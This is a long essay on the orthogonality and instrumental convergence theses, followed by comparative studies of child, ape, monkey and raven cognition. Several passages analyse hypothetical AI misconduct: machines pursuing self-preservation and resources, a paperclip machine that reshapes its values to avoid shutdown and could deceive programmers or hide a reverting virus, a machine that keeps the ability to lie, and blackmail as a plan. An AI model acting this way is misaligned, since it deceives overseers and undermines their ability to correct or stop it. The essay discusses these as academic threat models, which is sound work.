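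Each planner lists the plans it can find, predicts their results, and picks the plan with the highest number in the column for its goal. The strong planner's better search helps with both goals. If the goal is paperclips, the weak planner picks the machine and gets 30, while the strong planner picks the factory and gets 60. If the goal is saving trees, the weak planner picks hand tools and saves 2, while the strong planner picks the reserve and saves 40.

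The strong planner can also have a mixture of the two goals. If it values a tree at two paperclips, the reserve scores 85 and the factory 60, so it picks the reserve. Whatever the mixture, the strong planner can't do worse than the weak one by its own standard, since it has found every plan the weak one found and two more.

The strong planner does worse than the weak one on the goal it was not given. When the goal is paperclips, the weak planner saves 1 tree and the strong planner saves none. When the goal is trees, the weak planner makes 10 paperclips and the strong planner makes 5. People who cared about trees would therefore have a reason to prefer that a paperclip planner stayed weak.

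The example assumes that the search is separate from the goal, so changing what the planner wants doesn't change the list of plans or the predictions. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that classical decision theory takes this separation for granted, though it is unrealistic for minds that evolved. What an animal learns depends on what it needs to survive, so its knowledge already reflects its values.

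Real planners can't consider every possible plan, and their goals affect which ones they consider. A machine that had spent years making paperclips might know a lot about wire and nothing about forestry. If someone changed its goal to saving trees, it would plan poorly until it learned more about forests. This is a good reason to doubt that engineers could always change a machine's goal without reducing its ability. It's a weaker reason to doubt that an equally able machine could have the goal of saving trees, since another machine could have spent those years learning about forests.

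### Possible, easy and likely

People use the name "orthogonality thesis" for several claims, and the arguments above support some of them much better than others. Bostrom and Armstrong mainly defend the claim that any level of intelligence can, in principle, be combined with any goal.

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, distinguish a weak and a strong form of the thesis. The weak form says that more or less any level of intelligence can go together with any final goal in at least one environment, while the strong form says they can go together in every environment. They think the strong form is false, because a machine surrounded by other powerful agents might have a reason to change its own goals.

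Suppose a paperclip machine needs help from Alice. Her help would bring it 50 paperclips, and it promises her a reward of 10 paperclips in return. Once she has helped, the machine would do better to keep the 10, so Alice expects it to break its promise and refuses. If the machine could make itself want to keep promises, and let Alice see the change, it would end up with 40 paperclips instead of none. Miller and colleagues argue that fierce competition among equally powerful machines could push them all to make changes like this until their goals were nearly the same. A machine with no serious rivals would not have this reason to change. The argument also requires that others can see at least part of a machine's goals, and that the machine can't fake the change.

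Another version says that every goal is equally easy to give to a superintelligence. The 2026 post *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* also uses "strong", but for the claim that a bizarre goal adds no special difficulty to building one. Bostrom thinks it would be easier to make an AI that calculates digits of pi than one with humanlike values, and he warns that engineers might know how to build the intelligence without knowing how to give it a particular goal. A machine that already had the goal of promoting human welfare might plan as well as one with the goal of calculating pi. But a programmer can write a test for a correct digit, and nobody has written one for human welfare.

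In practice, what matters most is how likely a machine is to have a particular goal, which doesn't follow from that goal being possible. Suppose that developers use one training method a thousand times and get 999 machines whose goal is to save trees and one whose goal is to make paperclips. Another method produces 999 paperclip machines and one tree machine. Both methods can produce both kinds of machine, so the thesis is true in either case and developers can't use it to work out which method is safer.

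Some people argue that a superintelligence with a goal that doesn't suit people is almost certain, not just possible, because only a tiny fraction of all possible goals would. This would follow if training picked goals at random, with an equal chance for each one. But a process that isn't random can produce rare results. Authors don't pick letters at random, for example, so almost no published book is gibberish, even though almost every possible string of letters is. Armstrong himself expects developers' methods to focus on "a narrow target in the space of goals". Developers could still miss the target or choose the wrong one. As he points out, programmers often get exactly what they specified and then realise that they wanted something else.

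Estimating the chances requires evidence about training. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) accepts that trained systems sometimes pursue the wrong goal in a new situation, but argues that no known case comes close to the kind of error that would lead to catastrophe. In one case, a system collects keys and ignores chests, and the paper observes that any current language model could explain why that would be a mistake. This confuses ability with values, because a model that can explain what people wanted may still pursue a different goal. The paper's stronger point is that many of the known cases involve very simple systems, which may be weak evidence about advanced ones.

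The selection-pressure post is also about likelihood. It argues that when agents compete and improve themselves, those that value intelligence itself will tend to win, so the process would lead to neither human morality nor paperclip-making. Even if this is right, a superintelligent paperclip-maker could still be possible, though rare or short-lived. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) interprets the orthogonality thesis more modestly, as the claim that training a very capable system doesn't guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare. Bostrom's and Armstrong's arguments support this modest claim. Whether moral insight, reflection or further learning would change a machine's goals is a separate dispute.

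### Why agents with different goals can act alike

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that some instrumental goals help with almost any final goal. He argues that this makes it possible to predict some of a machine's behaviour even without knowing its final goal. Suppose the strong planner could first spend a day raising money, which would double the result of every plan. With a paperclip goal it would make 120 paperclips instead of 60, and with a tree goal it would save 80 trees instead of 40. It would start by raising money in both cases, so somebody who watched it for only that day couldn't tell which goal it had.

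Bostrom names five goals that many agents would share. An agent can usually do more to achieve its final goal if it continues to exist, keeps that goal, becomes more intelligent, has better technology and gets more resources. Even a modest final goal might not limit how many resources an agent uses. A machine whose goal was to make exactly 32 paperclips could go on using resources to check that it had counted correctly, as long as checking didn't set back any of its goals.

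These tendencies have exceptions. More intelligence isn't worth having if it takes too many resources, and Bostrom mentions the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. Rivals might also have already claimed all the resources. Philosophers disagree about which goals belong on the list. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* argues that agents with most possible final goals would tend to seek power if they were good at choosing means to their ends. It notes that the philosopher Gallow accepts that some instrumental goals are widely shared but doubts that power is one of them.

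Bostrom also describes an AI whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi. It would cooperate with people as long as that was the best way to do so, and destroy them once it expected that to yield more digits. Anyone who had inferred its values from its earlier behaviour would have been wrong.

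## Objections that greater intelligence would change a mind's goals

Many children want to live on sweets, but most stop wanting this as they learn more about food and teeth. A machine might outgrow a goal such as making paperclips in the same way. If every machine did, a superintelligence with a pointless goal would not keep it for long, even though Bostrom and Armstrong can describe such a machine without contradiction.

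### The argument from moral truth

The objection that knowing right from wrong would make a machine behave well has three premises:

- Some moral claims are true whatever anyone wants or believes, a view known as moral realism.
- A sufficiently intelligent mind would discover these truths.
- A mind that discovered them would act on them.

If all three are true, a sufficiently intelligent mind would act morally whatever goal it started with.

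The premise about acting is a strong form of motivational internalism, the view that sincerely judging an act right brings some motive to do it. The ordinary form is too weak for the argument because a stronger desire can override that motive, as Bostrom pointed out. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) calls the argument's combined premises the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and notes that philosophers dispute every one of them.

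One of Häggström's examples shows why the argument needs both moral realism and internalism. Suppose a machine's only goal is to win games of Go, and someone tells it that killing everyone would be bad. If "bad" means "leading to fewer wins", the machine can check the claim, which may be false. If "bad" means "against the Ten Commandments" or "causing more suffering than pleasure", the machine can agree and carry on, since it cares only about Go. Moral realism would give "bad" a meaning that doesn't depend on anyone's goals, and internalism would make the machine care about badness in that sense.

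People who think greater intelligence would change a mind's goals often compare ethics with mathematics. A machine able to take over the world would have to know calculus, they argue, so it would be odd if it couldn't work out that cruelty is wrong. But the machine needs correct calculus for its plans to work, whereas it could still make paperclips while mistaken about ethics. Reasoning is also good at exposing contradictions, but many terrible goals don't contain any. Parfit's man who doesn't mind agony on future Tuesdays, for example, never contradicts himself. A moral realist can reply that reason also lets us recognise that some things are worth wanting. That may be true of people, but someone who doubts the argument would want it shown for every possible mind.

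Even if the argument is sound, it doesn't show that a superintelligence would want what people want, because a perfectly moral machine might have goals that hardly any human shares. Bostrom has considered the possibility that the true morality is hedonistic utilitarianism, on which only pleasure and suffering matter. As Häggström explains, a machine that acted on it would turn as much matter as it could into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are far from the best design for this, so the machine would kill us all. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which people keep the Milky Way and the other hundred billion galaxies are used to produce pleasure.

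### Aaronson on education

In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson argues, mostly from history rather than a theory of ethics, that intelligence and goals are related in practice. He says education has improved people's goals as well as their ability to achieve them, and credits it with helping to end slavery and emancipate women. If intelligence and goals were unrelated in practice, education would only make people better at getting what they already wanted, and we would have to prefer that anyone whose values we disliked stay ignorant.

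Scott Aaronson accepts that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips, just as some brilliant people care mostly about heroin. But he thinks it normally takes some effort to separate intelligence from good goals so completely. The orthogonality thesis places intelligence and goals at a right angle, meaning that they are independent. Aaronson instead believes in what he calls the "Pretty Large Angle Thesis", which allows some connection between them.

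Aaronson's account of moral progress is plausible, but Hume could have accepted it. Many people who defended slavery had false beliefs about the people they enslaved. Correcting those beliefs would have extended a sympathy they already felt for others. A machine with no sympathy could learn the same facts and feel nothing. It's also uncertain how much of the progress came from education. One commenter on *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, a post on the forum LessWrong that quotes Aaronson, was surprised that academics thought college made students more ethical, and suggested testing that claim.

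Aaronson also calls the Second World War a test of the orthogonality thesis on the scale of a civilisation. He says that most of the professors who became Nazis were second-rate, with a few exceptions such as the physicist Werner Heisenberg, and that the Allies won partly because their better morals attracted better thinkers. This argument is much weaker. Many of the scientists who joined the Allies were Jews who had fled for their lives, so their choice of side is little evidence of how intelligence affects values. The Allies also included Stalin's Soviet Union. And if decent countries do recruit better scientists because clever people like to live there, that preference does not show that intelligence changed their values.

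Aaronson's most convincing claim is that a machine wouldn't turn people into paperclips if one of its goals were "the pursuit and application of wisdom". This is easier to believe than the general moral argument, because such a machine would already care about being wise. But its good behaviour would then depend on somebody having given it that goal, so intelligence alone wouldn't be enough. Aaronson also doubts that powerful AIs will pursue one thing obsessively. He points out that ChatGPT's goal could be described as being helpful, predicting the next piece of text, both or neither.

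### Whether the case for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept that any level of intelligence can serve any goal, but only in one sense of "intelligence". They summarise the standard argument for AI risk as follows:

- Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
- Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
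- Therefore, superintelligent AI poses a risk to humanity's existence.

Müller and Cannon say that the claim about control concerns general intelligence, which includes everything people can do with their minds, while the claim about goals concerns instrumental intelligence, only the ability to find means to a given end. If "intelligence" changes meaning between the two claims, the conclusion doesn't follow.

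Müller and Cannon consider what happens to the argument that superintelligent machines would be dangerous if "intelligence" has the same meaning throughout. If it means general intelligence, a superhuman machine should be able to reflect on its goals and change them, as people can, so it might not keep a bad goal. If it means instrumental intelligence, it is hard to explain why the machine would be dangerous. Programs already play Go far better than people and threaten nobody, because they have no information about anything beyond the board. A dangerous Go program would have to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine capable of these thoughts would never think that some things are more important than winning at Go.

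They compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to follow orders, and general intelligence to the general of an army, who has to keep deciding what the problem is. The general may give up a battle, but only an instrumental goal has changed, because the general still wants to win the war. They also describe an adult who lets a young child win at chess. The adult cares about the child's enjoyment as well as the game, which is a goal that a chess program lacks, but having this extra goal doesn't require a different kind of intelligence.

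Müller and Cannon list four ways a superintelligence might fail to act on better goals. It might be unable to reflect on its goals, never bother to, reflect without ever changing them, or change them without acting on the new ones. They reject all four because people do reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the result. Häggström agrees about the first and fourth. A mind that exceeds people in every way must be able to reflect on its goals, because people can. And a machine can't adopt a new goal without acting on it, because in AI research a machine's goal is whatever it acts to achieve.

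He is less sure how often a superintelligence would reflect on its final goals. People seem to do this more than other animals do, so a superintelligence might do it more than people do, but he admits this is a wild extrapolation. The answer might depend on how engineers design the machine.

The dispute is mostly about whether reflection would lead a machine to change its final goal. Häggström imagines a paperclip machine considering whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. Until it changes its goal, it will judge both options by how many paperclips they would produce. If it expects to make a million paperclips by keeping its goal and a thousand by switching, it will keep its goal. Researchers call this tendency goal integrity.

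The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't rise above this narrow standard. Häggström replied that if it did, its final goal had never been paperclips, but something like making paperclips until it found a worthier project. This reply is too easy, because it lets us redescribe any change of goal as the discovery of an older one. Häggström later admits that the reply is a bit circular, since it assumes that a mind can have a stable final goal.

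He does allow for exceptions. A more powerful machine might capture the paperclip machine and order it to start caring about ecosystems. The captor would destroy the machine and every paperclip it finds if the machine refuses, but would look after a mountain-sized heap of 10^17 paperclips if it obeys. The paperclip machine would then agree to stop wanting paperclips, because doing so leads to more paperclips.

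Häggström argues that a Go machine could certainly consider whether killing people is bad, as we can. Its conclusion would depend on whether the claim is true independently of the machine's goal. More intelligence makes a mind less likely to accept falsehoods, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If no moral claims are true in that independent sense, a superintelligence might reject our moral beliefs because it reasons well.

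Häggström's reply defeats the objection that the argument needs two kinds of intelligence. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* makes the case for risk by assuming only skill at means-ends reasoning. A machine that could outplan people in business, science and war would be very hard to control, even if it never considered what was worth doing. It would have to understand people's ethics to predict them, but it could do that without having any ethics itself, just as con artists understand honesty very well without being honest.

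The remaining objection is mostly the argument from moral truth. Reflection would reliably improve a machine's final goals only if there were moral truths for it to discover and discovering them would motivate it. Müller and Cannon consider the possibility that a machine might have moral insight without the motive to act on it. They question whether this is possible at all, and say that anyone who relies on it has to defend it. This is a fair demand on anyone who is certain that a superintelligence could keep any goal.

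Someone who claims only that there is a risk needs to show much less. As Häggström points out, uncertainty about moral realism reduces the risk without removing it. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% if the moral argument is unsound and zero if it is sound. If we give the argument a 20% chance of being sound, the risk falls only to 8%. Müller and Cannon also accept that AI with purely instrumental intelligence could do very great damage if people designed or used it badly.

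### Goals that depend on understanding

Goal integrity depends on a machine knowing what its goal refers to. In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Jessica Taylor (2024) argues that what a goal refers to can change as the machine learns. A mind can only want things it can represent, so a mind with no idea of number can't want to prove theorems. As a mind becomes more intelligent, it replaces some of its concepts with more accurate ones, and nobody has found a satisfactory general method for translating goals from the old concepts into the new ones. Taylor concludes that a mind's goals will tend to change as its intelligence increases.

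Suppose someone who devotes their life to protecting fish, and thinks that whales are fish, learns that whales are mammals. They could stop protecting whales, or decide that they had always cared about large sea creatures, and their original goal doesn't determine which. Similarly, a machine with the goal of making paperclips might have to decide whether a clip too small to hold paper counts, or whether a simulated one does. Some goals can't be kept at all. Miller and colleagues mention a machine whose goal is to get as many souls as possible into heaven, and which then works out that there is no heaven.

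Taylor suggests that paperclips make most sense as a goal at around the human level of intelligence, and that a mind with a much better understanding of the world would find the category unnatural. That might make such a goal less likely, but people can care about things that don't appear in their best theories, as a physicist can want a cup of tea. A superintelligence could presumably also define "paperclip" as precisely as it liked, though different definitions might lead it to do very different things.

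Taylor also argues that some values limit how intelligent an agent can be. Suppose someone has an apple and would pay a penny to swap it for a pear, another penny to swap the pear for a plum, and a third to swap the plum for an apple. After three swaps they have an apple again and are three pence poorer, and they would make the same trades again. An agent like this will struggle to achieve anything, so we should expect very intelligent agents to have more consistent preferences. But consistency rules out very few goals, since a machine could consistently prefer either more paperclips or fewer. Taylor accepts that this counts against the view that all intelligent minds end up with the same goals.

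Another of Taylor's arguments is that we can't cleanly separate what an agent values from what it believes. Suppose that two farmers are choosing between rice and wheat. Rice yields 6 tonnes in a wet year and 1 in a dry year, while wheat yields 3 and 5. Farmer A thinks that wet and dry years are equally likely, but cares twice as much about each tonne grown in a wet year. Farmer B cares equally about every tonne, but thinks that wet years are twice as likely as dry ones. Their expected scores are:

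| | Rice | Wheat |
|---|---|---|
| Farmer A | ½ × 2 × 6 + ½ × 1 = 6.5 | ½ × 2 × 3 + ½ × 5 = 5.5 |
| Farmer B | ⅔ × 6 + ⅓ × 1 = 4.33 | ⅔ × 3 + ⅓ × 5 = 3.67 |

B's scores are always two thirds of A's, so the farmers will make the same choice whatever crops are available. An observer can't tell from their choices whether they differ in values, beliefs or both. Taylor argues that greater intelligence obviously changes beliefs, and that it probably changes values too if we can redescribe values as beliefs.

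Taylor considers this one of the weaker arguments, and it seems to fail once the farmers learn something. If reliable records show that half of all years are wet, A has no reason to change and still plants rice. B now expects 3.5 tonnes from rice and 4 from wheat, and switches to wheat. The records corrected B's mistake about the weather but left A's unusual preference unchanged, because that preference wasn't a mistake about anything.

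Taylor replies to this kind of objection with logical induction, a method for giving probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Programs bet on the statements, a theorem prover settles the bets where it can, and the betting odds serve as probabilities. Some statements are undecidable: the axioms can neither prove nor disprove them, so bets on them are never settled. Their probabilities could end up almost anywhere, much as final goals could, but they still shift over time because they have to fit with the probabilities of other statements. If an agent stored its values as opinions about how good various outcomes are, more thinking would change these opinions without forcing all such agents to agree.

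This is a good model of some people. Someone who thinks hard about ethics may notice that two cases they had treated differently are alike, and change their mind about one of them. It's less clear that every machine would store its values like this. An engineer could try to build one with a fixed counter for paperclips and a separate system for making plans. Taylor doubts the separation would last, because a powerful search for good plans might produce a smaller program with goals of its own, which then takes control. This could happen, but it would be a failure of that engineer's design, and it doesn't show that every design would fail.

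Taylor calls the view that all final goals converge as intelligence increases "diagonality". Taylor rejects both this view and the claim that a bizarre goal adds no special difficulty to building an intelligent agent. Under Taylor's intermediate view, the obliqueness thesis, greater intelligence changes values without making them all the same. Taylor's rough guess is that intelligence and values are only "3 degrees off", far from Aaronson's pretty large angle, but Taylor admits it's unclear what this number measures.

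These arguments give some reason to doubt one account of how a superintelligent paperclip machine might arise, but they do little to show that such a machine is impossible. According to a comment on *Orthogonality is expensive*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, people often use the orthogonality thesis to suggest that a simple AI with a silly goal will become vastly more intelligent and keep that goal. The thesis does not address whether a goal would survive that process. If Taylor is right, the machine might try to preserve its goal and still end up with a different one.

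A change in goals would not necessarily be good for people. Taylor says that obliqueness doesn't imply that superintelligences would be morally good, and suspects that superintelligence may require large changes from current human values. If so, a machine that began with exactly our values could come to hold different ones.

### A machine that rewrites its own goals

Intelligence could also lead a machine to change its own goals deliberately, as in the ultimatum about the mountain of paperclips and the paperclip machine's bargain with Alice. Miller and colleagues argue that a more intelligent agent will find more such changes worth making because it better understands how others will react. Its goals will therefore depend partly on its intelligence.

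They illustrate this with a story about a paperclip machine that reaches human-level intelligence and realises that its programmers will probably turn it off. Like Alice, the programmers would not believe a bare promise, so the machine rewrites itself to care equally about paperclips and their wishes, and makes its code easier to read so that they can check. If it would have made 1,000 paperclips before being turned off, and now expects to make a million over a long life spent partly helping them, the change is well worth it by its old standard. Later it gives a third of its concern to humanity as a whole, because people outside its circle of concern have reason to fear it. By the time it is powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips, it no longer wants to.

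The machine, which originally cared only about paperclips, now cares about people only because they could once turn it off, though the change looks like moral growth. Miller and colleagues say it would have served its original goal even better by fooling the programmers and keeping that goal. It might also sincerely change its values but hide a virus in its code to change them back later. Its new self would then have to search for the virus.

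A machine would not necessarily make itself honest, either. Miller and colleagues imagine a machine defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. If the machine can't lie, it will say when the castle is strong, and attackers will leave. If the castle is weak, attackers will infer this from the machine's silence and destroy the castle. If everyone knows that the machine can lie, attackers will learn nothing from what it says and will cautiously raid the fields instead. Suppose the machine loses 100 if the castle is destroyed and 20 if the fields are raided. An honest machine loses 50 on average and one that can lie loses 20, so this machine has a reason not to become honest.

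A series of changes can even reverse a machine's original goal. Suppose that the paperclip machine forms an alliance with a machine that wants thumbtacks, and to build trust, both rewrite themselves to value the two equally. They then meet a powerful third machine that wants as many thumbtacks and as few paperclips as possible, and it threatens war unless they adopt its values. They agree because, by their new standard, peace would produce enough extra thumbtacks to make up for having no paperclips. The first machine now wants as few paperclips as possible, although each change seemed worthwhile at the time. To avoid this, its first rewrite would have needed a rule against any later change that its original self would have regretted, but such a rule would make it a less trustworthy ally.

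Goal integrity is therefore less reliable than Häggström's comparison of two goals suggests. But these changes move a machine towards whatever values help it deal with those around it. The results may suit us if those others are humans who can switch it off, but there is no obvious reason they would if the others are mostly machines.

### Whether intelligence and values have to develop together

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (August 2026), Francis Heylighen of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel argues that intelligence can't work without values. Any agent in the real world has far more courses of action than it could examine, which is part of what AI researchers call the frame problem. Even in chess, with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, there are 30^60 possible sequences, or about 4 × 10^88. An agent therefore has to ignore nearly all its options without checking them, and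 Heylighen says that its values determine which ones deserve attention. Animals acquired these values along with their knowledge through evolution. He concludes that a powerful intelligence serving a single separate goal, such as making paperclips, is so implausible that we can dismiss it.

Heylighen's account of animals is convincing. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before it finds out whether the berry is poisonous. The taste both carries information about the world and motivates the animal to act, so dividing it into a belief and a value would be artificial. Evolution added many more signals, from pain to a sense of fairness. These often conflict, and Heylighen thinks this makes animals more adaptable, because no single concern can fully control their behavior.

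He says that language models solve the frame problem in a similar way. By learning to predict human writing, they absorb people's values along with their knowledge, so they consider only continuations that people would find plausible. He believes that a language model asked to design a system that makes as many paperclips as possible would never suggest human flesh as a raw material.

The argument depends on a very broad meaning of "values". Heylighen defines them as systematic preferences, which covers both an agent's final goals and its sense of what is worth looking at. An intelligent agent needs that sense, but a chess program can learn which moves are promising while its only goal is to win, and such programs beat everyone alive despite the 4 × 10^88 sequences. A paperclip machine would likewise have to learn to track steel prices and ignore most poetry, but it wouldn't have to learn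 to care about people, except as far as they could help or get in the way.

Heylighen also argues that a machine could never remove every obstacle to making paperclips, because the list of obstacles, which would include termites, sunspots and nesting birds, would never end. This is true, but people have built cities without removing every obstacle to building them. A machine would only have to deal with obstacles better than its opponents did.

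Language models also support Heylighen's conclusion less strongly than he suggests. He accepts that one might try to save a user from being fired by looking for material to blackmail the user's boss with. Blackmail is a plausible step in many human stories, so learning from human writing doesn't rule it out. Heylighen expects developers to prevent obvious cases like this with further training. That may work, but then the further training is responsible for part of what he credits to intelligence.

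At most, Heylighen has found a strong tendency in minds that evolved, and perhaps a weaker one in machines that learn from them. The tendency doesn't favour any particular set of values. If a mind's values come from the same history as its intelligence, we should expect a mind with a very different history to have different values. Heylighen thinks today's language models lack the drive for dominance that evolution gave people, because developers select them for being useful. But he warns against AI agents that can copy themselves, because selection would favour whichever agents made the most copies, and they might compete with people for electricity. He expects their intelligence to make them far more dangerous than an ordinary computer virus, so even he thinks a very capable mind could have values that conflict with ours.

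## Experiments comparing human and great-ape cognition

Nobody can yet test a superintelligent machine built to make paperclips, but researchers can give people and great apes the same problems. People outperform apes in mathematics, medicine and engineering, but an educated adult has had years of help from teachers and books, and relies on tools that other people invented. To compare the two kinds of mind, researchers have to separate what a person can work out alone from what a society has taught them.

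### The Primate Cognition Test Battery

The human brain is roughly three times as large as a great ape's. According to the general intelligence hypothesis, the extra size makes people better at all kinds of mental tasks, from remembering to planning. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested this against their own cultural intelligence hypothesis, which holds that people evolved special skills for communicating with others and learning from them. Under this hypothesis, children use these skills to learn everything else from the people around them, so a child who grew up outside any human culture would develop few distinctively human abilities.

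Researchers can tell the hypotheses apart by testing children who are too young for school. If humans simply have more general intelligence, young children should outperform apes by about the same amount on every kind of task. If the cultural hypothesis is right, the children should do much better than apes on social tasks and about as well on physical ones.

Herrmann and colleagues tested 106 chimpanzees aged 3 to 21 at sanctuaries in Uganda and the Republic of Congo, 32 orangutans aged 3 to 10 at a care centre in Indonesia, and 105 German children aged two and a half, who had been talking for about a year. Each worked through the Primate Cognition Test Battery, a set of 16 tasks that took three to five hours spread over several days. In most tasks an experimenter sat across a table, hid a reward and let the child or ape point to a hiding place. These are the percentages of correct responses:

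| Task | What the child or ape had to do | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial memory | Remember where rewards are | 91 | 95 | 85 |
| Object permanence | Follow a reward that moves out of sight | 79 | 64 | 60 |
| Rotation | Follow a reward when the tray turns | 55 | 56 | 46 |
| Transposition | Follow a reward when its cup changes places | 57 | 70 | 47 |
| Relative numbers | Choose the larger amount | 71 | 66 | 64 |
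| Addition numbers | Choose the larger amount after the experimenter adds more | 64 | 69 | 61 |
| Noise | Infer from a rattle which cup holds the reward | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| Shape | Infer from a bump or tilt where the reward is | 83 | 68 | 64 |
| Tool use | Fetch a reward with a stick | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| Tool properties | Choose the tool that will work | 71 | 61 | 63 |
| Social learning | Solve a problem after watching someone solve it | 86 | 10 | 7 |
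| Comprehension | Use a person's cues to find a reward | 84 | 63 | 65 |
| Pointing cups | Show a person where a reward is | 72 | 74 | 73 |
| Attentional state | Gesture in a way that suits where a person is looking | 59 | 34 | 26 |
| Gaze following | Look where a person looks | 45 | 22 | 17 |
| Intentions | Work out what a person is trying to do | 85 | 59 | 56 |

On the physical tasks, which ranged from spatial memory to tool properties, children and chimpanzees both averaged about 68% and orangutans 59%. On the social tasks, children averaged about 74%, chimpanzees 36% and orangutans 33%.

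Chimpanzees outperformed children on the transposition, addition numbers and tool use tasks, while children did better on the object permanence, noise, shape and tool properties tasks, and on every social task except pointing cups. Neither species therefore did better on every task, even among the physical ones. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that the results did not support the general intelligence hypothesis, because greater general ability should have put the children equally far ahead on physical and social tasks.

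The averages depend heavily on two tasks, though. The researchers sorted the 16 tasks into six groups, such as space and causality, and gave each group equal weight within its domain. Social learning is the only task in its group, so its three trials supply a third of the social score. Without it, the children's lead over chimpanzees on social tasks falls from 38 points to about 20. The tie on physical tasks depends largely on the single trial with a stick. Without that trial, the children lead by about 5 points on physical tasks, still much less than their lead on social tasks.

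Herrmann and colleagues noticed that the children did well on causality tasks when they didn't have to handle a tool, and they offered another possible explanation, that people may be special in their grasp of hidden causes in general. These causes can be physical, like the food that makes a cup rattle, or mental, like the wish that makes a person reach for a cup.

The tie also doesn't last. *On the working memory of humans and great apes* (Read, Manrique and Walker, 2022) summarises a later study in which Victoria Wobber and colleagues compared 48 children aged two to four with chimpanzees and bonobos of the same ages. The children did better on social tasks at every age. On physical tasks, they were about level with the apes at two and then pulled ahead. This pattern is expected whether children use social skills to learn everything else or have a higher general intelligence that takes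 a few years to show.

### Whether the comparison was fair

Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, argue that studies of this kind can't show that evolution made children socially cleverer than apes, because the groups differ in much more than species. They find that the groups in the battery experiment differed in testing environment, earlier experience, recruitment, procedure and age. For example, the apes sat in cages, while the children sat in a laboratory with a parent nearby. All the children were two years old, and all the apes were at least three.

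They compare this with the US Army's intelligence tests of a century ago. Immigrants who had lived in the country longer scored higher, and one psychologist credited this to better European ancestry, though the obvious explanation was that they knew more English and more about American customs.

In one experiment, children were better than apes at using a pointing gesture to find a hidden object. But two of the eight apes, an orangutan called Chantek and a chimpanzee called Erika, had lived among people since they were young and did about as well as the children. Two animals is a very small sample, and Leavens singled them out afterwards, but their scores are what we would expect if understanding a pointing gesture takes practice.

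Small details of procedure can also affect the results. Another team put toys less than two metres from one-year-olds and food six metres from apes. About half the children pointed without moving, but none of the ten apes pointed until they had moved closer. When Leavens and colleagues put food roughly as far from 166 chimpanzees as the toys had been from the children, about half the chimpanzees signalled without moving.

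Cages and age can't easily explain the whole pattern, since the same chimpanzees did about as well as the children on physical tasks. Upbringing is a more plausible explanation because it would help mainly with the social tasks. A German two-year-old has always lived with people who point at things and talk about them. Herrmann and colleagues reply that their apes had grown up in close contact with human carers, and that bolder apes did no better on the social tasks, so shyness was probably not the problem. But living with a carer at a sanctuary is quite different from growing up in a family. The battery is convincing evidence that ordinary toddlers and sanctuary chimpanzees differ in social skill, but much weaker evidence about how much of that difference is innate.

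### Monkeys and ravens on the same tasks

Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the battery's tasks to 13 long-tailed macaques and 5 olive baboons and found surprisingly little difference from apes, which have larger brains for their size. Chimpanzees did better than the macaques on space and causality, but better than the baboons only on causality. Their lead on causality came mainly from a task that required using a stick, which no monkey managed to do. The monkeys and apes did not differ significantly on quantities, communication or social learning.

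The macaques even outscored both ape species on the battery's "theory of mind" tasks, which concern what other individuals see and intend. They followed the experimenter's gaze on 57% of trials, more often than the German children did. Following a gaze may be little more than a reflex, and Schmitt and colleagues don't conclude that macaques understand minds better than apes do.

Pika, Sima and colleagues (2020), in *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, adapted the battery for eight hand-raised ravens, which pecked at their choices and didn't have to use a stick. They tested the birds at 4, 8, 12 and 16 months, though one raven stopped taking part during the second round. The ravens did clearly worse than the apes on spatial tasks and about as well, or slightly worse, on the rest, and they already performed at this level at four months old. The ancestors of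 birds and mammals diverged about 300 million years ago, so if the scores are valid, very different brains can perform at similar levels.

It's doubtful how much scores on the test battery mean. When another team gave it to four species of parrot, the parrots did no better than chance on any of the six groups of tasks, although other experiments have shown that parrots can be very capable. Pika and colleagues suspect that the choice of tester mattered, because the people who tested the ravens had also raised them. They also report that a reanalysis of the original chimpanzee and child scores did not support the division into social and physical abilities, and found a separate spatial ability instead.

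It seems more likely that the battery is too coarse to separate baboons, ravens and chimpanzees than that they are about equally intelligent. Schmitt and colleagues point out that many of the tasks came from research on child development, so the tasks may miss differences between other species. This weakens the claim that toddlers and chimpanzees are equal in physical understanding, because a test that can't distinguish chimpanzees from baboons might also fail to distinguish chimpanzees from children.

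### Ayumu's memory for numbers

In the most famous case of apes outperforming people, Inoue and Matsuzawa of Kyoto University reported in *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (2007) that young chimpanzees had a better working memory for numerals than human adults. Working memory is the ability to hold information in mind while using it.

Inoue and Matsuzawa taught three chimpanzee mothers and their young to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in order on a screen. In the main test, five numerals appeared briefly before white squares covered them, and the chimpanzee had to touch the squares in the order of the hidden numerals. Guessing would succeed once in 120 attempts on average. The numerals stayed visible for 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds, and the shortest time is too brief for the eyes to search the screen. Inoue and Matsuzawa compared Ayumu, the best of the young chimpanzees, and his mother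 Ai with nine university students.

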